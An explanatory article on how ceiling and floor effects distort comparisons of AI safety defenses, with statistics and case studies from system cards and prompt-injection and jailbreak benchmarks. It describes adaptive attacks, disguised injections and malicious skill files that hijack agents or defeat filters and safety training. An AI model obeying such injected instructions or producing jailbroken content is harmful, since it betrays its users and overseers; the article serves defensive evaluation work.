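# Ceiling and floor effects in comparisons of AI safety defenses

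## What ceiling and floor effects are

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy for the people taking it that many of them get the highest possible score. A floor effect occurs when the test is so hard that many get the lowest. Suppose a teacher gives a class of sixteen-year-olds twenty single-digit sums. Nearly everyone scores 20, including both the best mathematician and the pupils who struggle with fractions. If the teacher instead sets twenty problems from a university algebra course, nearly everyone scores 0. The pupils differ in ability, but neither set of marks shows it. Statisticians call a mark at either limit a censored observation, meaning a result known only to lie at or beyond that limit. A pupil who scores 20 can do sums at least that well, but the mark doesn't show how much better.

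The same thing happens when researchers test defenses that protect AI systems against misuse. They attack each defense with a set of prompts, count how many attacks work, and rank the defenses by that count. If almost all the attacks fail, or almost all work, defenses of very different strength get nearly the same score.

### Attacks, defenses and judges

Most of the attacks in these tests are jailbreaks or prompt injections, which attackers often combine. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a language model to produce something it would normally refuse to, such as instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection works because applications put untrusted text in the same input as their own instructions, so the model can treat a sentence in a web page or an email as an instruction. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates direct injections, which come from the user, from indirect ones,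 which come from outside material that the system reads. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by their aim, which is to get around the safety rules in a jailbreak and to take over the task in an injection.

A defense is anything meant to stop an attack, whether the model's own training, a filter, an added instruction, or the whole system. A judge, either a person or another model, reads each response and decides whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, calculate a rate per attempt. They evaluate one response to each attack prompt and divide the number of responses that break their safety standard by the number evaluated. Other researchers allow k tries at each harmful goal and count the goal as reached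 if any try works, so their rate is always equal or higher. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines.

A small comparison looks like this. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a jailbreak benchmark, gives one ASR for each pairing of defense and attack on Vicuna-7b, an old open model. Here are four of the defenses against two of the attacks, which go by the names ICA and Morpheus:

| Defense | ASR against ICA | ASR against Morpheus |
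|---|---|---|
| PPL (filter for improbable text) | 1% | 55% |
| Prompt Guard (classifier that looks for attacks) | 2% | 50% |
| RA-LLM (re-checks the request with parts removed) | 2% | 5% |
| Safety-Tuned (extra safety training) | 5% | 43% |

Someone who ran only ICA would see four good defenses with ASRs within 4 points of each other. Under Morpheus the spread is 50 points, and PPL, which had the lowest ASR under ICA, has the highest. Some of that reversal may be specific to these attacks, since a filter can work against one attack and not another. But nobody could have predicted from the ICA column that RA-LLM's ASR would be so far from the others' under Morpheus.

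Some researchers report refusal rates instead of attack success rates (ASR). *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares defenses with an undefended baseline by the share of unsafe prompts that the model fails to reject, after a judge model has sorted the responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The refusal rate on harmful requests and the ASR would add up to 100% if every response were either a full refusal or a success for the attacker, but some responses are neither. Maple and colleagues count every clear refusal as safe, along with any response that treats the subject neutrally, doesn't endorse the harmful act, and offers no more than background or common knowledge. The two rates can therefore add up to less than 100% but not more. If the refusal rate on harmful requests is near its ceiling, at 99%, the ASR must be near its floor, at 1% or below.

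The converse is less certain. A model that cannot decode a scrambled request may give a harmless answer without refusing, and Maple and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the low ASRs of encoding attacks in their benchmark. Without a qualifier, "floor" means an ASR near 0% and "ceiling" means an ASR near 100%.

### Robustness and the score

An attack success rate (ASR) estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, given a stated kind of attacker and a stated definition of success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens it to the survival rate among patients in a drug trial, which is evidence of how the drug would do among patients in general. One can posit that the probability of a successful attack depends on the strength of the defense itself, called its robustness and written θ.

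How θ turns into a score depends on the attack. Let b be the attack's difficulty, meaning how strong a defense must be to have an even chance of stopping it. The simplest usable assumption is

P(defense stops the attack) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

and the ASR per attempt is one minus that. Plotted against θ, the formula gives the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. Where θ equals b, the defense stops half the attacks. The curve is steepest there, so a small gain in robustness moves the score a lot. Well to the right, where the defense far outclasses the attack, the curve flattens out just under 100%, and well to the left it flattens out just above 0%. A defense can go on getting stronger in either region with hardly any change in its score.

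Researchers also use this curve to measure what models can do. *Messier* (2026) applies it to AI agents and the tasks they attempt. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies a version of it to whole benchmarks, on the reasoning that scores rise roughly in line with capability until a benchmark becomes too easy or too hard, and that the transitions are probably smooth. The paper uses this form mainly because it is simple. Defenses may not follow the curve. For example, a filter with a specific weakness may stop sophisticated attacks but let a crude one through, and a single number θ describes such a filter badly. Still, any score bounded between 0% and 100% has to flatten somewhere, and the logistic curve is a convenient way to see how fast. It is also the starting point of item response theory, a family of methods for estimating θ and b from test results.

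The S becomes a straight line once the score is in log-odds. The odds of a refusal are the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of none, so a refusal rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.94. If refusing and stopping the attack come to the same thing, rearranging the formula gives

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − b

which means that one more unit of robustness always adds one unit of log-odds, or, equivalently, multiplies the odds by e (about 2.72). What this does to the refusal rate depends heavily on where the defense began:

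| Refusal rate before | Odds before | Odds after | Refusal rate after | Extra refusals per 1,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 231 |
| 95% | 19 | 51.6 | 98.1% | 31 |
| 99% | 99 | 269 | 99.6% | 6 |

The defense improves by the same amount in every row. A test of 100 requests would very probably reveal the improvement in the first row. In the last row, the same test would produce an average of one successful attack against the weaker defense and about 0.4 against the stronger. If the requests succeed or fail independently, the chance that both defenses refuse all 100 is roughly one in four. The six extra refusals in the last row are still worth having, because they cut successful attacks from 10 in 1,000 to fewer than 4. At the opposite end, a defense that goes from refusing 1% of harmful requests to refusing 2.7% has also gained a full unit.

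An imperfect judge can make the curve flatten before it reaches 0% or 100%. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless responses as successes, even a perfect defense has an ASR of about 5%, and a tester who looks only for zeros will miss this floor. Errors of that size are plausible. Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against a set of human-labelled responses and found that it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the violating ones. These error rates cannot hold across their whole benchmark, because the same judge rated only 18.65% of responses under attack as unsafe. The labelled set presumably contained more of the difficult cases.

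### Why defenses get the same score

Two defenses with the same score may be equally strong. They may also differ in strength but both score so close to the top or bottom of the scale that the difference barely shows. Or the test may have too few trials to distinguish a real difference from chance. Running more trials fixes the last problem. In principle it also helps when scores are near the limits of the scale, but the number of trials needed rises quickly, so it is usually better to change the attacks. If two defenses still score the same in a larger test with attacks of suitable difficulty, that is fairly good evidence that they are equally strong, at least against attacks of that kind.

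*ACEA* (2026), an arena that pits attacking systems against defending ones, contains a clear example of a floor effect. The arena's weakest combination of defending framework and model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% when it protected one target model. When the same combination protected a more permissive target, the attacker succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds. The first target's own safety training had stopped the attacks, and the defense had contributed little or nothing.

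Small samples are harder to spot, because a zero looks the same whether it comes from ten trials or ten thousand. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) reports four policy settings for AI agents that all recorded zero judged successes on a shared set of episodes, in a corpus with 130 defended episodes per defense. At the usual 95% level, zero successes in 130 independent trials are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%, and zero in ten with a rate of up to 26%. The paper also found the records of these runs consistent with the models recognizing the injections on their own. If so, the test was out of range as well as small, because the policies had little left to stop.

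The MLCommons results show both problems. Maple and colleagues gave eight models 24 undisguised requests each about violent crime, and 1.56% of the responses were unsafe. That is three responses out of 192, so at least five of the eight models must have tied at zero. When the researchers wrapped the same requests in jailbreaks, the unsafe rate rose to 16.67%, which leaves much more room for the models to differ.

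### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers define benchmark saturation in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated whenever differences in score no longer separate models of different capability. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) also require the top models to be statistically indistinguishable and their scores to be close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the term is stagnation. The narrower definition of saturation suits defenses better because saturation and stagnation need different fixes. A comparison of defenses is therefore saturated when the scores are so close to 0% or 100% that the tester can no longer tell the defenses apart.

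Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, using an index based on how tightly the top scores cluster. Their count probably includes some benchmarks where progress has stalled below the true ceiling, because they treat the best score so far as the ceiling. An attack success rate (ASR) has known bounds, aside from judge errors, so it is easier to tell saturation from stagnation when evaluating defenses.

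*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) contains an example of stagnation. Against one class of attack, the undefended system had an ASR of 74% per attempt, with a 95% interval from 69% to 79%. A guard model, which is a separate model that screens for attacks, lowered the ASR to 3%, but five of the six other safeguards left it inside the undefended system's interval. Those five scores are hard to tell apart, but they had plenty of room to rise or fall, and the guard model's result shows that the test could detect a strong defense. The most likely explanation is that the five safeguards do very little against this attack, although with 300 attempts per safeguard, the test could have missed a benefit of a few points.

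### When equal scores mislead

A score near a bound can be harmless. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral, and a problem only where it does not reflect real mastery of the task. If the attacks in a test are a fair sample of the ones a system will meet, and every defense stops nearly all of them, the defenses may be good enough. But scores this close together make it hard to choose between the defenses or to tell whether last year's work improved them.

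A team that tested ACEA's weakest combination only on the well-trained target would have seen no successful attacks. It might then have used the same defense on the permissive model, where attacks succeeded in 70% of rounds. The opposite mistake is to drop a defense that works. In the ICA column of *TeleAI-Safety*, RA-LLM and Prompt Guard tie at a 2% attack success rate, and a buyer who saw only those figures would sensibly choose the cheaper one. If that was Prompt Guard, the buyer would have given up a defense that limits Morpheus attacks to a 5% success rate for one that lets half of them through.

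A ceiling can also hide progress. *The Harris hip score*, a review of a scale that surgeons use to follow patients with hip problems, notes that patients who reach the top score may keep improving without the scale recording it. The review sets the acceptable limit at 15% of patients with the maximum score. A developer whose model already refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a test has much the same problem. A year's work that added a full unit of robustness would raise the refusal rate only from 99% to 99.6%, which could look like little progress.

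## Cases in which different defenses received the same score

### Refusals: OpenAI's standard set and its replacement

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests and their results, reports that one of the company's main safety tests had stopped giving useful information. The test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, is a set of requests for things that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content or illicit advice. A grading model classifies each response, and the score is the share of responses not classified as unsafe. A score near 100% therefore means an attack success rate (ASR) near 0%.

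OpenAI's recent models all scored close to 100% on this set, and the remaining differences looked like noise. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor, o3, in one category of requests about personal data and slightly better in another, but OpenAI found neither difference statistically significant.

OpenAI replaced the set with what it calls Production Benchmarks, which are multi-turn conversations that resemble real use of its products. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company built them around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Differences between models reappeared, including losses that a developer who saw only near-perfect scores would have had little reason to look for. The fast model gpt-5-main did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on requests for illicit help, both violent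 and nonviolent, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the exploitation failures and judged them low in severity. The drop on threatening hate speech took gpt-5-main to roughly the level of o4-mini, which scored only 72.4%.

The GPT-5 card contains another comparison with scores near the ceiling, which OpenAI did not describe as saturated. The test inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests. Across four categories, gpt-5-thinking scored between 99.5% and 99.9% and o3 between 98.5% and 99.5%, and OpenAI called the two models generally on par. But on violence prompts, gpt-5-thinking scored 99.9% and o3 scored 99.2%, which is one unsafe response in a thousand versus eight. Whether that gap is real depends on how many prompts were tested, but an eightfold difference would matter to anyone who expects many attacks. By March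 2026, OpenAI had replaced this test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts its approach during a conversation with the model. On the new test, GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2.

The Production Benchmarks have lasted longer. Scores from different cards are not comparable, because OpenAI keeps changing its policies, graders and datasets, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has results for seven models side by side. They run from GPT-5.1 to the three versions of GPT-5.6, which go by the names Sol, Terra and Luna. Each figure is the percentage of responses that the grader did not find unsafe:

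| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | 5.6 Sol | 5.6 Terra | 5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Extremism | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 100 | 98.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Violent illicit behavior | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 94.0 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
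| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Other sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
| Gore | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 60.0 | 58.5 |

This benchmark is partly saturated. All seven models score within 1.3 points of the maximum on nonviolent illicit behavior. GPT-5.1 scored 80.8% on hate, but scores in that category are now close to the maximum. Scores in several other categories have stayed in the 90s, which is closer to stagnation than to saturation. Some of the remaining failures may be borderline cases or grading errors that no model could avoid. Only gore still has a lot of room for improvement, and the newest models score worst on it.

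The categories also seem small. Every extremism score in the table matches a fraction with a denominator of 53, and every gore score one with a denominator of 65, so those are probably the numbers of conversations. If so, GPT-5.5 failed four extremism conversations and GPT-5.4 failed none, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The three models that tied at 100% could each have a true failure rate of up to 5.5%. The difference in gore between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna is 19 conversations out of 65, which is much too large to explain by chance.

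A very large sample can reveal differences that a set of this size misses. Before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last response in each, and counted the violations. Forbidden sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. The corresponding row of the Production Benchmarks slightly favored Sol, which scored 94.8% to GPT-5.5's 94.4%. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold and did not correct for the number of categories it compared, so the increase could be a false alarm. Still, a few dozen difficult conversations could not have shown whether it was real.

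The Production Benchmarks were still in use in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's new flagship, did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across OpenAI's safety evaluations, and that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, performed comparably to GPT-5.6 Sol on the Production Benchmarks. But on high-risk biological requests in a separate set of fixed jailbreak prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the attacks and GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8%.

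That margin probably overstates the general difference in robustness, because OpenAI's attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. The Production Benchmarks have a milder form of the same bias, since a model starts at a disadvantage on a test that includes its own failures. But half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so GPT-6 Sol cannot simply have memorized them. Ordinary users' difficult conversations and deliberate attacks test different things, so two models can tie on one and differ widely on the other.

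The jailbreak set may also soon stop being useful for comparing models. Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of the attacks in each of the five categories, so a successor has little room to improve. In the same card, OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. On another test, in which users try to override a developer's instructions, Astra kept following those instructions 99.99% of the time.

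### Prompt injection: AgentDojo and three other benchmarks

Scores on OpenAI's refusal tests reached the ceiling mostly because its models improved. In comparisons of prompt injection defenses, attack success rates can reach the floor merely because the attacks are weak.

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as email or banking software. It has four simulated settings (banking, Slack, travel and an office workspace) and 949 security tests, in which an agent works on a legitimate task while an injection waits in the material it reads. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used it to compare defenses for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Besides the ASR they recorded benign utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present, and utility under attack, the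 share it completes when one is. Six of the defenses had ASRs at or near 0%:

| Defense | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Sanitizer with Minimizer | 0.0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | not given | 68.7% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 68.0% | 32.9% |
| MELON-Aug | 1.3% | 76.3% | 52.5% |

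The researchers designed the Sanitizer and the Minimizer themselves. The Sanitizer is a language model that rewrites tool outputs to leave out anything that looks like an injection. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to its tools. CaMeL confines the agent inside a custom program interpreter that enforces fixed policies. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete injections. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it takes the same actions. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier results for CaMeL, PromptArmor or either version of MELON, so they used the published figures.

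The six ASRs span 1.3 points, while benign utility spans 23 points and utility under attack spans 36. Three defenses have an ASR of zero, so someone choosing by ASR alone might pick CaMeL, even though the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was about 20 points lower with CaMeL than with the Sanitizer. Those two completion rates have margins of error of about 10 and 6 points, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

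A more extreme tie occurred on τ-bench, a benchmark of realistic conversational tasks to which the researchers added data-stealing attacks. The Sanitizer and an injection detector both had an attack success rate of 0%. Without an attack, the agent completed 59.1% of its tasks with the Sanitizer and 6.9% with the detector. An agent that completes so few tasks is hard to hijack, so the detector's 0% is weak evidence of how well it distinguishes injections from ordinary text.

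Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the low ASRs largely to the attacks, many of which use fixed phrases or formatting that a language model can easily recognize. The clearest evidence comes from their tests on another benchmark, InjecAgent. Its basic attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4o only 8.3% of the time. Its "enhanced" attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time, probably because they look more obviously malicious. Even a perfect defense could therefore lower the ASR for the enhanced attacks by only 3.8 points. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so defenses can be compared only by their ASRs.

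Faulty scoring made the comparisons harder to interpret and the last column of the table less trustworthy. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection overwrites information that the agent needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill it has to pay. The agent then cannot finish the task even if it ignores the injection, which puts an artificial ceiling on utility under attack for every defense. Other tasks have overly strict checks. In one, the agent has to send a summary of an article to a colleague, and the benchmark marks the task as a failure unless the colleague's inbox has gained exactly one message. An agent that sends the right summary and one stray message fails. After such problems were fixed, the utility under attack of undefended GPT-4o rose from 60.9% to 72.2% against one of AgentDojo's attacks.

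Agent Security Bench, the remaining benchmark, had a fault that inflated the ASR. It counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls one of the attacker's tools, but it also adds those tools to the agent's selection whether or not the agent chose them. With this fault, undefended GPT-4o had an ASR of 73.6%. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the ASR fell to 9.25%. The correction is surely right, since a prompt injection is supposed to work by influencing what the agent does. But it also moves the benchmark close to the floor, because a defense can now lower the ASR by at most about nine points.

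To see what stronger attacks would do, the researchers tested PromptArmor and the Sanitizer on the Slack tasks in three stages, and moved to the next stage only where the earlier ones had failed. The first stage was an existing AgentDojo attack. The second used seven templates that disguise an injection as routine information. The third was an adaptive attack, which means that the attacker revises it in response to the particular defense it faces. Here a language model had ten rounds in which to do so. The cumulative ASRs were:

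| Defense | After existing attack | After disguised injections | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |

The gap between PromptArmor and the Sanitizer grew from 8 points to about 45. Utility scores would not have shown this difference, because the agent scored 57.5% with either defense. Most of the change came from the disguised injections, which are fixed templates, so even a non-adaptive attack can show a difference between two defenses. The adaptive stage affected the Sanitizer more, partly because PromptArmor had already failed on most tasks by then.

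The same people designed the Sanitizer and these attacks, which is a reason for caution about the gap. The disguised injections exploit a weakness of defenses that look for suspicious text, and the Sanitizer is designed to avoid that weakness. An independent team working on all four AgentDojo settings might find a smaller gap.

### Twelve defenses from floor to ceiling

The three-stage attack left the Sanitizer in the lower part of the scale and PromptArmor in the upper part, with neither at the very end. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) moved most of the 12 defenses they tested from one end of the scale to the other. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to have ASRs near 0%. Many of those earlier figures came from static attacks, fixed texts written without regard to the defense under test. Others came from general-purpose search methods with small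 computing budgets.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks with large budgets. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated prompts, tested them against the defense, and used the best ones to write new prompts. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defense, they chose the attack they expected to work best, and they checked the successes by hand to exclude any that had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

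Three of the defenses work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks off text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimized instruction against jailbreaks. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the adaptive search had a success rate above 95% against both. Two adaptive attacks on RPO had success rates of 96% and 98%.

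Defenses that train the model against known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign's published attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and StruQ failed in every case tried. Among four filters, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

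The other two defenses rely on keeping something secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a hidden key to repeat, on the theory that an injection would distract it. The attackers evaded the detector and made the protected model do their task with over 80% accuracy, about what they would expect with no defense. MELON's published ASR in the AgentDojo table was about 1%, but the attackers reached 76%.

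Nasr and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the defenses, which would put PIGuard first and Circuit Breakers last. No common procedure exists for testing such defenses, so the researchers followed each original paper's own method and added some further benchmarks. An attack on StruQ succeeded if it made the model print a fixed phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded if it produced harmful content. The type of attack also varied. The original near-zero figures came from equally varied tests, so neither set of scores can be used to rank the 12 defenses.

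Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Nasr and colleagues found ASRs as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching under AgentDojo's static attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also used AgentDojo, with GPT-4o and one static attack, and found an ASR of 41.7% for Spotlighting and 27.8% for a defense that, like Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's prompt. These differences between tests of the same method are much larger than the differences between most of the 12 defenses at the ceiling.

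MELON's 76% has a similar problem, because it came from an attacker with no explicit knowledge of how MELON works. When the attacker had full knowledge of the defense, the ASR rose to 95%, level with Spotlighting. The case for PIGuard as an exception is somewhat stronger, because the same search method got above 90% against the three other filters, which makes the comparison fairer. But one score of 71% under one kind of attack is weak evidence for a ranking.

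The human contest produced another kind of ceiling. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants succeeded in every scenario, where success meant that at least one of several hundred people broke it. With that many attackers, defenses of quite different strength can all end up with a 100% attack success rate. The contest also yielded 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. These counts can't be used to rank the defenses either without knowing how many attempts people made against each.

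The new scores can refute a claim that a defense stops attacks in general. An ASR of 96% under an attack that a determined person could run is enough, whatever the other defenses score. The researchers deliberately measured only whether each defense could withstand a well-resourced attacker, not how hard it was to break, so a defense broken in an hour and one that took a week could both have an ASR of 95%. The researchers still see a use for filters as one layer of protection, because filters are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

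### Agents: a ceiling for some models and not others

Nearly every score in Nasr and colleagues' results lies near the ceiling. Scores can also reach the ceiling in one part of a comparison and stay well below it in another. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Aider, each with five language models. An agent program is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and working instructions. Each of the 75 combinations counts here as a defense.

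The test scenarios are long, with a median of 97 tool calls. In each one, the agent's legitimate task stays the same while the attacker changes the agent's surroundings, such as its files, tools or stored memory. After every round, the attacker gets feedback and uses it to choose the next change. An attack counts as successful only if both a fixed program and a judge model mark it as successful.

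The overall ASR was 85.0%. Of the 75 combinations, 42 reached at least 90% and 23 exceeded 97%. All but one of those 23 used Qwen-3.7-Max or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 was far lower, between 38.2% and 65.4% depending on the agent program. Four programs stand out from the rest, so this table lists them separately and gives a range for the other eleven:

| Agent program | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Qwen-3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
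|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven others | 89.1–100% | 58.5–65.4% | 89.3–93.6% | 97.1–100% | 97.8–99.5% |
| Codex | 85.8% | 58.4% | 84.2% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| OpenClaw | 85.6% | 52.5% | 83.2% | 86.6% | 88.2% |
| Goose | 83.7% | 54.8% | 82.4% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Aider | 61.2% | 38.2% | 62.3% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| All 15 | 88.5% | 59.2% | 87.9% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The large differences are visible despite the ceiling. Opus's ASR is almost 29 points below the next model's, and incompetence cannot explain this, because Opus also completed more ordinary tasks than any other model (96.2%, against 80.8% for Qwen). Codex, OpenClaw, Goose and Aider have the four lowest ASRs with all five models, which is good evidence that something about the agent programs themselves affects ASR. Chen and colleagues attribute 73.6% of the variation in ASR to the model and 25.2% to the agent program.

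Aider's low ASR may overstate its resistance to attacks. It completed only 70.7% of ordinary tasks on average, the lowest share of any program, and an agent that abandons a task halfway may never reach the point where the attack takes effect. Chen and colleagues advise reading its results with this in mind. OpenClaw's lower ASR is more convincing because it completed 90.8% of ordinary tasks, the same share as another program called Hermes, but had an average ASR of 79.1%, compared with 87.5% for Hermes.

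Small differences in ASR with one model are a poor guide to how programs rank with another. With DeepSeek, eleven programs are within 1.7 points of each other, just below 100%. One of them, Kilo, has the lowest ASR of the eleven with DeepSeek but ties for the highest with Opus. Some of this may be chance, and some may come from particular programs suiting particular models. Either way, a buyer couldn't identify the safest of the eleven from the DeepSeek results.

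The Opus column leaves much more room for differences, yet the same eleven programs span only 6.9 points there. They may therefore be similar in strength, at least against this attacker. The DeepSeek and Qwen results alone couldn't support that inference, because the programs would have looked similar there whether or not they were. The two models' pooled ASRs are also nearly equal, at 94.6% for Qwen and 94.7% for DeepSeek, but this comparison doesn't show whether they would also be equal against a weaker attacker.

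Chen and colleagues tested weaker attackers against DeepSeek to find out which parts of their method mattered. The full attack had an ASR of 94.7%, which fell to 81.6% when the attacker could change only the instructions that the agent reads. Restrictions of this kind would lower the programs' scores below the ceiling, and running them on all 75 combinations would show whether the eleven tied programs get different scores.

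### What the cases share and where they differ

In each case, new prompts, a different measure, stronger attacks or another model revealed differences that the tied scores had not shown. The ties did not indicate how large those differences would be. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol were 80 points apart on one set of jailbreaks, while the eleven agent programs in OpenART stayed close together even with a model that left room for their scores to differ.

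The cases differ in how much work it took to tell the defenses apart. For the AgentDojo defenses, the benign utility figures were already in the same table as the ASRs, so anyone could have used them without running another attack. OpenAI had to collect new conversations, and needs to keep doing so as its models improve. Nasr and colleagues ran by far the most demanding attacks, but the defenses they tested remain the hardest to rank, because the attacks moved most of the scores from one end of the scale to the other. Bhagwatkar and colleagues learned more about the relative strength of PromptArmor and the Sanitizer from a fixed set of seven templates, which happened to defeat one defense most of the time and the other only occasionally.

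## Checking whether a comparison is saturated

In most of these cases, researchers learned that the comparison was saturated only when a harder test separated the tied defenses. Checks that take less work can reveal saturation beforehand. It makes sense to start with those that need only the numbers of trials and successes, then read transcripts or run new attacks.

### Intervals around a zero

The quickest check is to put an interval around each score. For a score of zero this takes one line of arithmetic. If the true attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is p and the attempts are independent, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

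upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives the earlier bounds of 2.3% for 130 trials and 26% for 10, and a bound of 4.2% for 70. Many papers report two-sided intervals, whose upper limits are 2.8% for 130 trials, 5.1% for 70 and 31% for 10.

Bhatti and Vaddina re-analyzed tests in which AI agents loaded skill files (instructions that extend what an agent can do) containing hidden malicious commands. Without a defense, attacks succeeded in 50.5% of episodes. Four policy settings had no attacks judged successful in the same 130 episodes: asking the user for confirmation, denying network access, auditing code before running it, and reviewing the plan a second time. A reader could easily conclude from this that all four work about equally well and let through at most 2.3% of attacks.

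But a failed attack is evidence for a defense only if it might have worked without the defense. For 30 of the 130 episodes, the dataset has no undefended run of the same model and attack. In another 30, the attack never worked on the undefended model either, which leaves 70. The agents also executed some runs in a single turn and others over multiple turns. Undefended attacks succeeded in 70% of multi-turn runs but only 23% of single-turn ones, and few of the defended runs were multi-turn. Once Bhatti and Vaddina also matched single-turn runs with single-turn runs and multi-turn with multi-turn, ten episodes remained.

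The attack failed in all ten GPT-5.4 episodes in each of the four settings, but succeeded in 63% of undefended episodes with the same model. If a setting had no effect, ten failures in a row would happen roughly once in 20,000 tries, so each setting probably had some effect. But a setting with a true attack success rate of 20% would also produce ten failures about 11% of the time, so we can't tell from these results whether the four settings are equally strong.

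Even the 2.3% bound assumes 130 independent trials, but these episodes repeat three attack texts on three models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of trials in a group of similar ones and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree. The 130 episodes fall into five combinations of model and attack, or 26 episodes per group. Even a ρ of 0.1 would make them equivalent to only about 37 independent trials. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and that the result shouldn't go into the exact formula above, so a careful analyst would model the groups directly.

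### How many trials a comparison needs

Intervals show how far off each score might be. Whether the test could have told two defenses apart depends on how many trials it had. For true ASRs p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials per defense. The factor 7.85 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The table applies the formula at different points on the logistic curve:

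| True ASRs | Difference in robustness (θ) | Trials per defense |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 27% | 1 unit | 66 |
| 5% and 1.9% | 1 unit | 540 |
| 1% and 0.37% | 1 unit | 2,700 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.7 units | 4,700 |

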